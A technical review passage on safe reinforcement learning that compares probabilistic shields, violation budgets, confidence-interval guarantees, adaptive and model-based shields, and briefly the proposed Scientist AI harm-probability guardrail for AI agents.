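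The shield also needs accurate transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, but it doesn't need the rewards or the parts of the environment that don't affect danger. In a Pacman test, for example, the model used to compute the minimum risks left out the coins but had to include the movements of the agent and the ghost, and it still had more than 100,000 states. If slips on the bridge were twice as common as in the model, accidents that take two slips would be about four times as likely, so a plan that used a 1% risk budget could have a risk of nearly 4%.

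*ProSh* needs no model because it learns the minimum future cost from experience. If its estimate is wrong by at most $\Delta$, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to $2\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\Delta = 0.001$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the excess can be up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points if each accident has a cost of 1. The guarantee is weakest early in training, when the estimate is likely to be least accurate.

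### Why a shield can't allow every safe policy

Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave policies that are already safe unchanged. Classical shields, which aim to rule out accidents completely, do both. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot, in general, do both when the permitted risk lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses an example in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that certainly ends in disaster. The maximum acceptable risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action only on the left or only on the right meets this limit, but one that chooses it on both sides has a risk of 100%.

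Suppose the agent has gone left and proposes the disastrous action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that would have been careful on the right. If the shield allows the action, it must block the disastrous action on the right to keep the total risk within 50%, which interferes with a policy that is careful on the left. The shield observes only the path the agent took, so it can't determine what the agent would have done on the other side.

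The violation budget avoids this problem by making the agent commit in advance. Before the fork, the agent can give the left side a budget of 1 and the right side a budget of 0, or the reverse. It can then follow either acceptable policy, but not the reckless combination. The learner must therefore choose budgets as well as actions. Heck and colleagues study shields that receive only the agent's history and proposed action probabilities, and which therefore depend on assumptions about the branches the agent didn't take.

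### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other branch. At each step, it adds up how much the agent's choices have raised the risk above the minimum, weighted by the probability of reaching each point. It allows a proposal if this total stays within the risk limit minus the starting state's minimum risk.

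In the three-state example, with a limit of 20% and a minimum risk of 10%, flipping a coin between the two actions in the first state raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so the optimistic shield allows it. The shield never blocks a policy that satisfies the limit, but it can also allow policies that exceed it. At the fork, a disastrous action on either side adds 50 points, which is exactly the limit there, so the shield allows it on both sides, and taking it on both makes the real risk 100%.

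A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere, so it requires enough caution to bring the worst-case risk down to the limit. In the three-state example, the worst case is 27.1%, so the agent needs 7.1 points of caution. The coin flip provides only 4.05 points, so the shield blocks it. This guarantees that the limit holds, but at the fork the shield blocks the disastrous action on both sides, even though taking it on one side would be acceptable.

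A saturated shield stays within the risk limit but would exceed it if it allowed any additional policy. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the disastrous action only on the left, and another only on the right. Others allow it on the left with probability up to $p$ and on the right with probability up to $1-p$. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for constructing a complete one.

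The practical method builds a shield gradually. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then considers choices the agent has proposed, each together with the history that led to it. It adds a choice if the riskiest policy allowed by the enlarged shield would still satisfy the risk limit. The order matters because accepting an unhelpful choice early can use up risk that a better one needs later.

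The choices can come from an existing log or from the agent's own episodes. If they come from the agent's own episodes, the shield can change only after an episode ends. If it changed during the episode, it could accept the disastrous action on the left whenever the agent went left and on the right whenever the agent went right. Each change would look safe when judged against the original shield, but the combined policy would have a risk of 100%.

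### How much the shields allowed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated environments, on agents whose behaviour was already fixed. The table shows the results for a delivery-drone agent that ignored safety, with a permitted risk of 20%. The δ-shield, an existing method, rates each choice by how much it raises the risk above the minimum for the current state.

| Shield | Risk of an accident | Choices allowed |
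|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | Almost 100% |
| Built during the agent's episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, using only the current state | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield had no useful effect here, while the log-based shield used all the permitted risk and allowed more than three times as many choices as the classical shield. The log-based shield lost most of this advantage when it didn't use the agent's history. But in a power-management task with the same limit, the version without history allowed 92.4% of choices, compared with 90.8% for the version with history, because each accepted choice applied to every visit to a state.

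In practice, the pessimistic shield was too conservative, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the δ-shield.

The more permissive shields need a lot of data because they can allow only choices they have already examined. A cautious drone agent had a 1.4% risk without a shield, below the 20% limit, but a shield built from a million of the agent's steps still blocked 14.5% of its choices. The shield built during the agent's episodes also slowed the simulation to about 700 choices per second on the drone task, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield.

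These tests measure how much a shield interferes with a fixed agent, so they don't show how quickly an agent would learn while using the shield. Heck and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the entire MDP, and they leave for future work the case where the designer knows only the safety-relevant part. RCRL's agent starts without knowing even the safety-relevant part, so it can't calculate the minimum risk of the rest of a run, which all of these shields need before their first decision.

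## Guarantees from confidence intervals on the transitions

A shield that limits the risk of a whole run needs transition probabilities before its first decision. If they are unknown, the designer can estimate them from data without a prior. The designer puts an interval around every transition probability, making the intervals wide enough that they probably all contain the true values, and then evaluates each action using the most dangerous probabilities within the intervals.

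An interval MDP is an MDP with intervals in place of exact transition probabilities. If every interval contains the true probability, an action that stays within the risk limit in the worst case also does so in reality. This holds for the particular environment the agent is in, not only on average over a prior.

### From counts to a worst case

Suppose the agent has tried an action $n$ times, and a share $\hat p$ of the trials led to a particular next state. If the trials are independent and the true probability is always $p$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

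$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\eta\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\eta^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability $\delta_T$ gives the margin to put on either side of $\hat p$:

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2n}}$$

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die thrown five times without a one. With $\delta_T=0.1$ the margin is 0.55, so the data show only that the probability of a one is at most 55%.

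A shield relies on all its intervals being correct at once. The union bound (Boole's inequality) lets the designer divide the permitted error among them. The bridge grid has about 10,000 transitions, so for 90% confidence in the whole model, each transition can have an error probability $\delta_T$ of only 0.001%. Because $\delta_T$ appears inside a logarithm, this smaller error probability only doubles the margin compared with 90% confidence in a single transition.

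The risk calculation then works backwards as in RCRL, but with the worst distribution that fits the intervals in place of the mean:

$$\hat\varrho^{\,n+1}(s,a)=\max_{P\,\in\,\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\hat\varrho^{\,n}(s')$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains every list of probabilities that lie within their intervals and add up to 1. For example, an action might lead to a harmless cell with probability 80% to 95%, to a cell with a 10% risk with probability 2% to 15%, and to an unsafe cell with probability 1% to 8%. We find the worst case by starting with the three lower limits, which add up to 83%, and giving the remaining 17 percentage points to the most dangerous outcomes first. The unsafe cell reaches its upper limit of 8%, the risky cell gets 12%, and the harmless cell stays at 80%. The worst-case risk is $0.08+0.12\times0.1$, or 9.2%.

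### How much evidence one action needs

Suppose the designer wants to be 90% sure that an action leads to an unsafe cell at most 5% of the time. The number of trials needed depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Trials with no slip | Trials with one slip | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior from Prior 2 | 30 | 62 | The prior describes how common each slip rate is |
| Cantelli's inequality on that posterior | 64 | 108 | The same prior, using only its mean and variance |
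| Exact binomial bound | 45 | 77 | Independent trials, a constant slip rate and a number of trials fixed in advance |
| One-sided Hoeffding bound | 461 | 500 | The same as for the binomial bound |

The exact binomial bound relies on the fact that if the true slip rate were above 5%, the chance of 45 trials without a slip would be below $0.95^{45}$, or 9.9%. Under Prior 2, the posterior probability of a slip rate above 5% after $n$ clean trials is $0.95^{15+n}$, so the prior counts as much as 15 clean trials. Prior 3 counts as much as 99, which makes the agent 99.4% sure that the slip rate is at most 5% before it has tried anything. The agent then needs less data if the prior is right, but it starts out just as sure on a floor where the slip rate is 20%.

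Hoeffding's inequality needs ten times as much data as the exact bound because it holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, including those that vary as much as a fair coin, whereas rare slips vary far less. When no slip occurs, the exact bound shrinks roughly as $1/n$, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

The 90% also means different things under Prior 2 and the binomial bound. Among environments drawn from Prior 2 in which the agent sees 30 clean trials, 90% have a slip rate of at most 5%. The binomial bound limits the chance of a wrong certificate to 10% in every environment whose slip rate is above 5%.

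Certifying the whole bridge at once takes more trials. With two-sided intervals and 90% confidence overall, each pair needs 238 trials using the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, or 2,442 using Hoeffding's inequality, even if the relevant slips never occur. For 2,000 pairs, the total is 476,000 or 4.9 million moves, whereas RCRL's runs of 500 episodes allowed at most 200,000. Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the required samples by up to two orders of magnitude by using better intervals and assigning less of the allowed error to transitions that matter less.

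### Checking the data more than once

A learning agent checks its data as it goes and runs more trials if the intervals are too wide, so the number of trials isn't fixed in advance. Suppose the slip rate is just above 5%. An agent that certifies the action only after 45 clean trials will wrongly certify it with a probability of just under 10%. If the agent also continues after a single slip and checks again after 77 trials, its total chance of a wrong certificate rises to 14.5%.

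*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out this error in most of the earlier algorithms it reviews. If an algorithm keeps checking the usual kind of interval indefinitely as samples arrive, one of the intervals is certain to exclude the true value, even if each is valid at its own sample size.

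One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. For ten checks on the bridge, this raises the Hoeffding requirement from 2,442 trials per pair to 2,902. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. By combining these with more targeted sampling, they needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool. Some confidence sequences use martingales, as the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues does.

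A posterior probability needs no such correction if the prior describes how environments arise, because the agent's reasons for checking don't change what the data imply.

### Adaptive shields

Brorholt and colleagues build their shield while the agent trains. They assume that the designer knows which next states each action can lead to (the graph of the environment), but not the probabilities. RCRL's priors on the bridge encode the same assumption. At regular intervals, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from all the counts so far and computes a new shield. It uses one of three estimators adapted from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022).

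The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimator gives a single value, the most probable one under a Dirichlet belief. With $K$ possible outcomes, $n$ trials and $n_j$ occurrences of outcome $j$, the estimate is

$$\hat p_j=\frac{n_j+w-1}{n+K(w-1)}$$

Brorholt and colleagues set $w=10$, so every outcome starts with nine imaginary observations. With five outcomes, an agent would need 135 trials without a slip before its estimated probability of a slip fell to 5%, compared with 15 for the mean under RCRL's Prior 1. Their strong flat prior may explain why the MAP agent almost never left the area around its starting point in one test.

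The PAC (probably approximately correct) estimator puts Hoeffding margins around the MAP estimate and divides the permitted error among the transitions. Brorholt and colleagues print the margin without its square root, apparently by mistake, since the work they build on includes it. More fundamentally, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed share, not to an estimate shifted by a prior. If a move on the bridge ends in an unsafe cell in 48 of 50 trials, the MAP estimate with $w=10$ is 60%, and the interval's upper limit is 95%, just below the true 96%. For rare slips, the shift raises the upper limit, which is the safe direction. The algorithm also reuses the full permitted error at every update, so the stated confidence doesn't cover the whole run.

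Linearly updating intervals (LUI) are the default. Each transition has a lower limit $l$, an upper limit $u$ and a strength $c$, which is the number of observations that the current interval is worth. New data change the limits to

$$l'=\frac{c\,l+n_j}{c+n}, \qquad u'=\frac{c\,u+n_j}{c+n}$$

The starting strength is 10 if the data agree with the current intervals and 5 if they conflict, so conflicting data count for more and can widen an interval again.

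These intervals are narrower than PAC intervals, but Meggendorfer and colleagues note that they can't support a PAC guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also says that they may not contain the true MDP, though they worked well in its experiments. They can miss it because their width shrinks as $1/n$, while the sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. If the true probability is 20% and the initial interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1 with strength 10, the interval is about 1 percentage point wide after a single batch of 1,000 trials. It contains the true value only about a third of the time, and its upper limit is too low about a quarter of the time. For a slip rate of 1%, the upper limit is almost always high enough.

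### Robust and optimistic shields

Confidence intervals on the transitions give a range of risks for each action, and a shield can use either end of it. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

Before any data arrive, a robust shield mostly relies on its fallback, which allows every action that is nearly as safe as the best one. If every action has some transition that could lead to danger, their worst cases are almost equally bad, so the fallback excludes few actions. The shield can rule out an action only if the graph shows that another is safer. An optimistic shield starts by allowing nearly every action. Under LUI, one accident in one trial raises the lower limit on that outcome's probability above 5%, but the shield doesn't block the action until its next update,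 which by default can be 1,000 episodes away, whereas RCRL revises its risk estimates after every move.

Brorholt and colleagues tested five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states, repeating each setting 100 times. They set the risk limit at 5% over the next 100 steps. In most environments, agents with the default robust shield had about as many accidents during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Unshielded agents generally had more accidents, even though they received a penalty for them.

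The difference was largest in an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. After training, unshielded agents had an accident in 99.2% of episodes and earned an average reward of 30.35. A shield based on the true probabilities reduced these figures to 4.5% and 19.86, and the adaptive shield reduced them to 3.9% and 8.27. The adaptive shield was therefore about as safe as the shield based on the true probabilities, but agents using it earned less than half as much reward.

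How often the shield changed also mattered. The table gives the final policy's probability of an accident in an episode when the default estimator is used.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

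More frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the first three environments. A shield based on less data may be more likely to keep the agent on an imperfect first route, the problem described earlier. In the gravity environment, frequent updates gave perfect safety, but the agent's reward was −2.32, so it probably learned to avoid the task. The first update temporarily lowered rewards in three of the environments because the agent had to adapt to a new set of allowed actions.

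In the aircraft environment, the accident rate exceeded 5% at every update frequency. The shield checks only whether the agent could stay safe from its current state, so it doesn't limit the risk accumulated over an episode. The fallback can also allow actions above the risk limit, and the agent ignores the shield on some exploratory moves during training. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted exploration to allowed actions, agents in the antlion and gravity environments missed better routes.

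Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making the limit stricter. RCRL does the opposite by lowering its required confidence over time. An optimistic start would give the agent data about more actions, but the accidents that provide the data would come early.

### A worst-case violation budget

The 2026 work on robust shielding by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does limit the risk of a whole episode. It combines Clopper–Pearson intervals with a violation budget, which the agent carries from state to state. The framework applies to robust MDPs, a broader class that includes interval MDPs and allows any set of possible transition probabilities. If the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and assigns budgets $b'_a(s')$ to the next states, its choice must satisfy

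$$\sum_a\pi(a)\max_{P\,\in\,\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,b'_a(s')\;\le\;b$$

Each next state must also receive at least its own minimum achievable risk, calculated for the worst case.

In the earlier example, an action leads to $s_1$, with a minimum risk of 1%, or to $s_2$, with a minimum risk of 30%. When the probability of reaching $s_2$ was known to be 10%, the action needed a budget of 3.9%. If the data only place this probability between 6% and 14%, the action needs $0.86\times0.01+0.14\times0.3$, or 5.06%. An agent with a budget of 5% must then refuse to take it every time. If more data narrow the interval to 8% to 12%, the action needs only 4.48% and becomes acceptable.

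By the soundness theorem, every policy that follows this rule keeps the chance of an accident during an episode within the limit, for any transition probabilities within the intervals. If we have 95% confidence that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, we can have the same confidence that the guarantee holds in the environment that produced the data, both during and after training.

The optimality theorem addresses the concern that the shield might exclude good policies. If the minimum worst-case risks are exact, the best policy under the shield does as well as any policy that is safe for all transition probabilities in the intervals. If the risks are only upper bounds, the possible loss shrinks as those bounds tighten. The shield can still exclude a policy that is safe in the real environment but not in the worst case.

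A further theorem bounds the reward lost through this exclusion, but the bound is loose. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the safest policy's worst-case risk is 4 percentage points below the maximum acceptable risk, and the learned probabilities for each action differ from the true ones by at most 0.1 percentage points in total variation. Even if every other error is zero, the theorem allows a loss of about 45% of the largest possible difference in reward. It guarantees that the loss disappears with unlimited data, but the guarantee is weak for a realistic amount.

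### Why point estimates can break the limit

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with one that treated the observed transition frequencies as the true probabilities. They tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, using from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With small and moderate samples, the non-robust shield frequently failed to meet the required level of safety, although its agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level in every test they could run.

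The failures occur because a risky action can show no slips in a small sample. If an action has a true slip rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 trials will show no slip, which gives an estimate of zero. With four such actions, the chance that at least one has an estimate of zero is 83%, and a shield that relies on the estimates will favour that action. RCRL's posterior mean never reaches zero, because the prior adds an imaginary slip, but RCRL also relies on a point estimate once the required confidence has fallen to zero.

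Robust shields had a different problem with small samples. In the slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were initially so wide that no policy could satisfy the limit in the worst case, so there was no shield to test. If a designer then collects data until a shield exists, the number of trials depends on the results, and intervals designed for a fixed sample size no longer have their stated confidence.

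The safety measurements are also less informative than the theorem. Each result comes from three training runs with 15 evaluation episodes each. Even if all 45 episodes had been safe, they would have shown only that the risk was at most 5%, with 90% confidence, which is not enough to confirm the 1% limit in one of the grid tasks.

### Where the data come from

In these experiments, the data came from a simulator that could start in any state and try any action. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, Pacman's 4,624 safety-relevant states would require about 92 million simulated moves for each available action. Some of those moves would lead straight into danger. On a real version of the bridge, trying one such move 238 times would cause about 228 accidents.

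A designer doesn't have to collect all of this data. Without data, an action's interval runs from 0 to 1, so a robust shield blocks the action if it could lead to danger and a safer one is available. The designer only needs evidence for the actions that the agent will use. But some of those may be beside an unsafe cell, where even 45 trials with a true slip rate of 1% have a 36% chance of causing at least one accident.

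Collecting the samples in a simulator avoids real accidents, but the intervals then describe the simulator's transition probabilities. They account for the limited number of samples but not for differences between the simulated floor and the real one. If the simulated floor is half as slippery as the real one, more samples narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities.

Data from earlier operation don't have this problem if the environment has stayed the same. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whose shield Brorholt and colleagues adapted, uses such data to improve an existing policy. In its Pacman test, the worst 1% of results with the shield were better on average than the full set of results without it, at every dataset size. However, the policies that supplied the data acted at random half the time in three of the four tests and 95% of the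 time in the other. An operator could hardly run such policies on dangerous equipment, and data from a careful human operator would contain little evidence about unusual actions.

Kueffner and colleagues state that their sampling explores unsafe states. Their guarantee covers the accuracy of the final result but not safety during sampling.

### A prior or intervals

Both approaches need some knowledge of which transitions are possible. Without it, no finite number of trials can rule out a rare transition that hasn't occurred yet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider the case where the possible transitions are unknown, but then the designer must supply a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. If that minimum is 1%, ruling out one unseen transition with 90% confidence takes 230 trials.

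A prior is useful mainly because it lets the agent act sensibly before it has data. Under Prior 2, the agent can already retreat from an edge, whereas an agent that uses intervals and has no data yet may rate every action equally bad. The main advantage of intervals is that nobody has to guess how likely each slip rate is. They also give a stronger guarantee about the whole model, because with the union bound there is a 90% chance that every interval is right. When RCRL requires 90% confidence for each action separately, up to one in ten of the actions it considers safe could exceed the limit, even with a correct prior.

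That stronger statement can make an agent far more cautious. Moving right from cell A on the bridge has a true two-step risk of 0.96%, just inside a 1% limit. Even an agent that already knew the chance of reaching cell B would need over 90,000 trials to measure the chance of slipping there precisely enough to certify, at 90% confidence, that the move is within the limit. An agent using the mean of Prior 3 can accept the move at once, but this decision is right only because the prior is accurate.

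Confidence intervals are therefore the better choice when the designer has an accurate simulator or plenty of data from safe operation. If the agent must collect its first data in the real environment, a deliberately pessimistic prior protects better at the start, but it gives no guarantee if the floor is worse than the prior suggests.

Both approaches also assume that the transition probabilities stay constant. Suilen and colleagues relax this assumption for LUI by capping the strength of old data. In the earlier example of a floor that ices over after 1,000 clean trials, ten slips in a row raise the estimate to about 9% with a cap of 100, compared with 1.1% for RCRL's Prior 1. In their test with a sudden change in the probabilities, LUI was the only method that found the best policy both before and after the change. They left PAC intervals out of that test because Hoeffding's inequality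 does not apply when the probabilities change.

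## Large and continuous state spaces

Counting transitions works only if the agent tries the same action in the same state many times. On the bridge grid, which has 2,000 state-action pairs, the agent can do this at least for the pairs along its route. A robot with six sensor readings, each rounded to one of 20 values, has 64 million states and, with five actions, 320 million pairs. At ten moves per second, trying every pair once would take about a year. Without rounding, the robot would almost never return to exactly the same state.

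RCRL's beliefs would then stay at the prior almost everywhere, because each observation changes the belief about only one state-action pair. Coarser rounding would give each pair more data, but it would merge states that need different treatment. If one state covered every position from 1 to 20 centimetres from a ledge, its slip count would mix harmless moves with nearly fatal ones.

### The cost of each decision

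The risk calculation copes better with a large map, because it involves only the states within reach. With $A$ actions and $K$ possible next states for each, the expected risks over $m$ steps take at most

$$A\,K\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{m-1})$$

multiplications. For two steps on the bridge, this gives 150 with five actions and 810 with nine. Mitta and colleagues report that adding the diagonal moves increased both the total training time and the time spent finding the allowed actions, though they give no general formula for the cost. In Pacman, an action can have up to about 25 next states, so extending the horizon from two steps to three raises the maximum from 3,250 multiplications to about 81,000.

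The variance looks far more expensive. Their formula sums over every state, every action and every pair of next states, which makes 320 million terms for a single action on the bridge. Nearly all of them are zero, because most transitions can't affect the next two steps. The rest simplify. If $d_j$ is the derivative of the total risk with respect to the probability of outcome $j$, one state-action pair contributes

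$$\sum_{j,k} d_j d_k\,\mathrm{Cov}[p_j,p_k] = \frac{1}{\alpha_0+1}\Big(\sum_j \bar p_j d_j^2 - \big(\textstyle\sum_j \bar p_j d_j\big)^2\Big)$$

so the work for each pair grows with $K$ and not with $K^2$. In a continuous environment, however, an action can have infinitely many next states, and the agent can't list them at all.

### Gaussian processes

The usual remedy is to assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption as a belief over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, based on the distance between the inputs. With a common choice of kernel, one exact observation reduces the standard deviation to 10% of its original value at a distance of a tenth of the kernel's length scale. At one length scale it is still 80%, and at three it is practically unchanged.

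Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause applied this idea to safe exploration in 2016. They used a Gaussian process to model how hazardous each state was, in an environment with finitely many states and predictable moves. The Gaussian process is therefore a substitute for RCRL's direct view of unsafe states more than for its transition belief.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use Gaussian processes for the transitions themselves. The next state is $f(s,a)$ plus random noise, and the agent doesn't know $f$. After $n$ episodes it has a mean prediction $\mu_n$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n$. It treats a function as plausible if, for every state-action pair $z$ and every component $j$ of the state,

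$$|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

where $\beta_n$ depends on the required confidence. The risk estimate is the highest expected cost of an episode under any plausible function, and the threshold is a cost budget. The agent applies this test to a whole policy before an episode, not to each action.

A cost budget is not a maximum probability. If every collision costs 1, a budget of 0.05 keeps the chance of a collision at or below 5% per episode, but a budget of 25 permits collisions in every episode.

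ActSafe first chooses, from the policies within the budget, those that lead to the states it is most uncertain about. The resulting data make it possible to prove that more policies stay within the budget, and after a fixed number of episodes the agent switches to maximizing the task reward. RCRL has no comparable search for information.

As and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The theorem requires at least one policy known at the start to be safe, Gaussian noise, and a kernel and complexity limit that fit the true function. They also prove that the agent eventually finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by safe expansion. The number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

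In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used only the mean prediction did. This comparison, which the RCRL experiments lack, supports adding a margin for uncertainty, though ActSafe ended up with a lower reward on the pendulum.

Exact Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because ten times as many observations require about 1,000 times as much computation. They are also hard to apply to camera images, according to As and colleagues.

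### Ensembles of world models

For images, they use several neural networks instead. Each network is a world model, which compresses past images and actions into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how that state will change. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree where data are plentiful, so their disagreement replaces the belief's variance. The risk estimate is still a pessimistic expected cost, and the threshold is still a budget.

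A handful of networks approximates a posterior only crudely. Even if five networks were independent draws from the exact posterior, there would be a 59% chance that all of them predicted a cost below the posterior's 90% quantile. Reducing that chance to 10% would take 22 networks.

The method builds on LAMBDA (2022) and *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024). Both optimize the task reward from the start, without a separate phase for finding additional safe policies.

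As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an untrained network safe without prior knowledge, so their image-based agents begin with 200,000 steps in which nothing enforces the safety limit. These steps are less than 5% of the data the agents collect, but a full 500-episode RCRL run on the bridge takes at most that many moves. The designer needs a simulator or a supervised setting for this phase.

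After it, ActSafe violated the limit much less than LAMBDA and two other methods on simulated robot-navigation tasks, averaged over ten runs, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On three harder versions with rare rewards, it violated the limit once.

### Simulated futures in a learned model

A shield can also use a world model to check individual actions. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) proposed learning the shield's model instead of having the designer supply it. Goodall and Belardinelli developed the idea in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and extended it in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024). Their *RECREG*, from October 2026, has a version for images that keeps the per-step risk allowances described earlier. Its world model learns to predict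 future latent states and whether each one violates the safety rule. To check a proposed action, the model simulates many futures in which the agent takes that action and then follows a backup policy trained to avoid violations. The shield estimates the risk as the share of these futures with a predicted violation and compares it with the step's allowance.

This definition of risk is almost the same as RCRL's, but the shield samples paths instead of listing them. The simulations account for the randomness that the model predicts, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

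Checking a small allowance by sampling also takes many simulated futures. If a designer divides a 5% limit equally among 1,000 steps, each step gets 0.005%. Confirming with 90% confidence that an action is within that allowance takes about 46,000 simulated futures without a violation. A designer can set a looser allowance by trial and error, but Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their formal guarantee then no longer holds.

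Goodall and Belardinelli's theorems cover environments with a finite number of states. If the learned model's error for every state-action pair is at most $\epsilon'/H$ in total variation, the errors over a horizon of $H$ steps add up to at most $\epsilon'$. For a 30-step horizon and a total error of 1 percentage point, every prediction must be accurate to within 0.033 percentage points. The number of visits that guarantees this accuracy grows with the number of states, so the bound gives no finite number for a continuous environment. For those environments, they assume that the model is accurate enough.

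They also assume that if an action's eventual risk is too high, its risk within the horizon already exceeds the allowance. The conveyor belt described earlier would satisfy this assumption only with a horizon of at least four steps. They suggest lengthening the horizon until the agent is safe enough, but on a real robot the designer might discover only through accidents that the horizon was too short.

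They tested the image-based version on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, with five runs per setting. One rule required the agent to surface only with a diver on board, keep enough oxygen and avoid being hit. Another required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Under both rules, the agent had a low violation rate and earned more reward than agents using the earlier shield or a penalty-based method. The first rule is a weak test of safety, because it largely describes good play, and an agent without a safety constraint also rarely violated it.

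In small environments with known transitions, Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their method with the shield that carries a violation budget. That shield can in theory reach the best reward within the limit, but it earned less than their method on all four tasks. On the bridge with a 5% limit, its average return was 0.933, compared with 1.000 for *RECREG*. They attribute this to how much the agent has to choose, since it must divide its budget among all the possible next states. This difficulty grows with the size of the environment, so simpler allowances may be preferable in large environments despite their weaker optimality guarantee.

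### Confidence in unfamiliar states

In RCRL's table, an untried state-action pair keeps the uncertainty of its prior. Methods that generalise can make confident, possibly wrong predictions about states missing from their data. Suppose a robot has crossed dry floor on both sides of a small icy patch. If the kernel's length scale is much larger than the patch, a Gaussian process will confidently predict that the ice behaves like dry floor. An ensemble can make the same mistake because all its networks were trained on the same dry-floor data, and using the worst of their predictions doesn't help if they all agree.

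A designer can check predicted risks against outcomes in data held out from training. But a cautious agent collects data only in states it already considers safe, so accurate predictions on that data are weak evidence that its predictions will be accurate when it first enters a new area. Holding out all the data from one building or type of floor is a harder test, though it covers only the kinds of novelty the designer thought of.

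The violation predictor also needs examples of accidents to train on, but a successful safety filter prevents the agent from producing them. The examples must come from a simulator, old records or an unsafe warm-up. RCRL avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can already recognise every nearby unsafe state.

### Progressive Safeguards

Omi and colleagues don't use a transition model. Their safeguard is a finite-state machine that reads labels such as "lava" and records whether the agent has broken a rule. It has no transition beliefs or numerical risk estimate. It uses a penalty instead of a risk threshold, so it discourages dangerous actions but doesn't block them.

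The agent starts with simple rules and later gets more permissive ones. In a grid based on Minecraft, it first learns to avoid lava altogether. A later safeguard allows it to cross lava after collecting wood and visiting a workbench. At each new stage, the agent starts from what it learned under the earlier rules.

This sequence led to fewer violations than training with the final rules alone, in ten runs on the grid and ten in a first-person game with image input. Ordinary reinforcement learning had orders of magnitude more violations on the grid.

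The accompanying theorem covers only the optimal policy, not accidents during training. Under the theorem, any penalty below the ordinary reward makes that policy as safe as possible if a safe policy exists. This claim seems too strong when rewards are discounted. In the earlier example, one route is short but has a 5% chance of a fatal slip, and the other is longer but safe. If the goal is worth 1, the short route is still optimal unless the penalty exceeds about 2.3 in discounted value.

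### Screening the actions of a general AI agent

An AI agent that writes software or sends messages has no list of states, and its designers can't label every harmful outcome in advance. In 2025, Bengio and co-authors proposed a separate system, Scientist AI, that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One component would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block it if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

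The design has the same parts as RCRL, except that it uses a learned posterior over theories instead of the Dirichlet table, and a description of harm in ordinary language instead of labelled unsafe states. As in RCRL, small risks add up. If a system takes a million actions a day and each has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, about 100 actions a day will be harmful on average.

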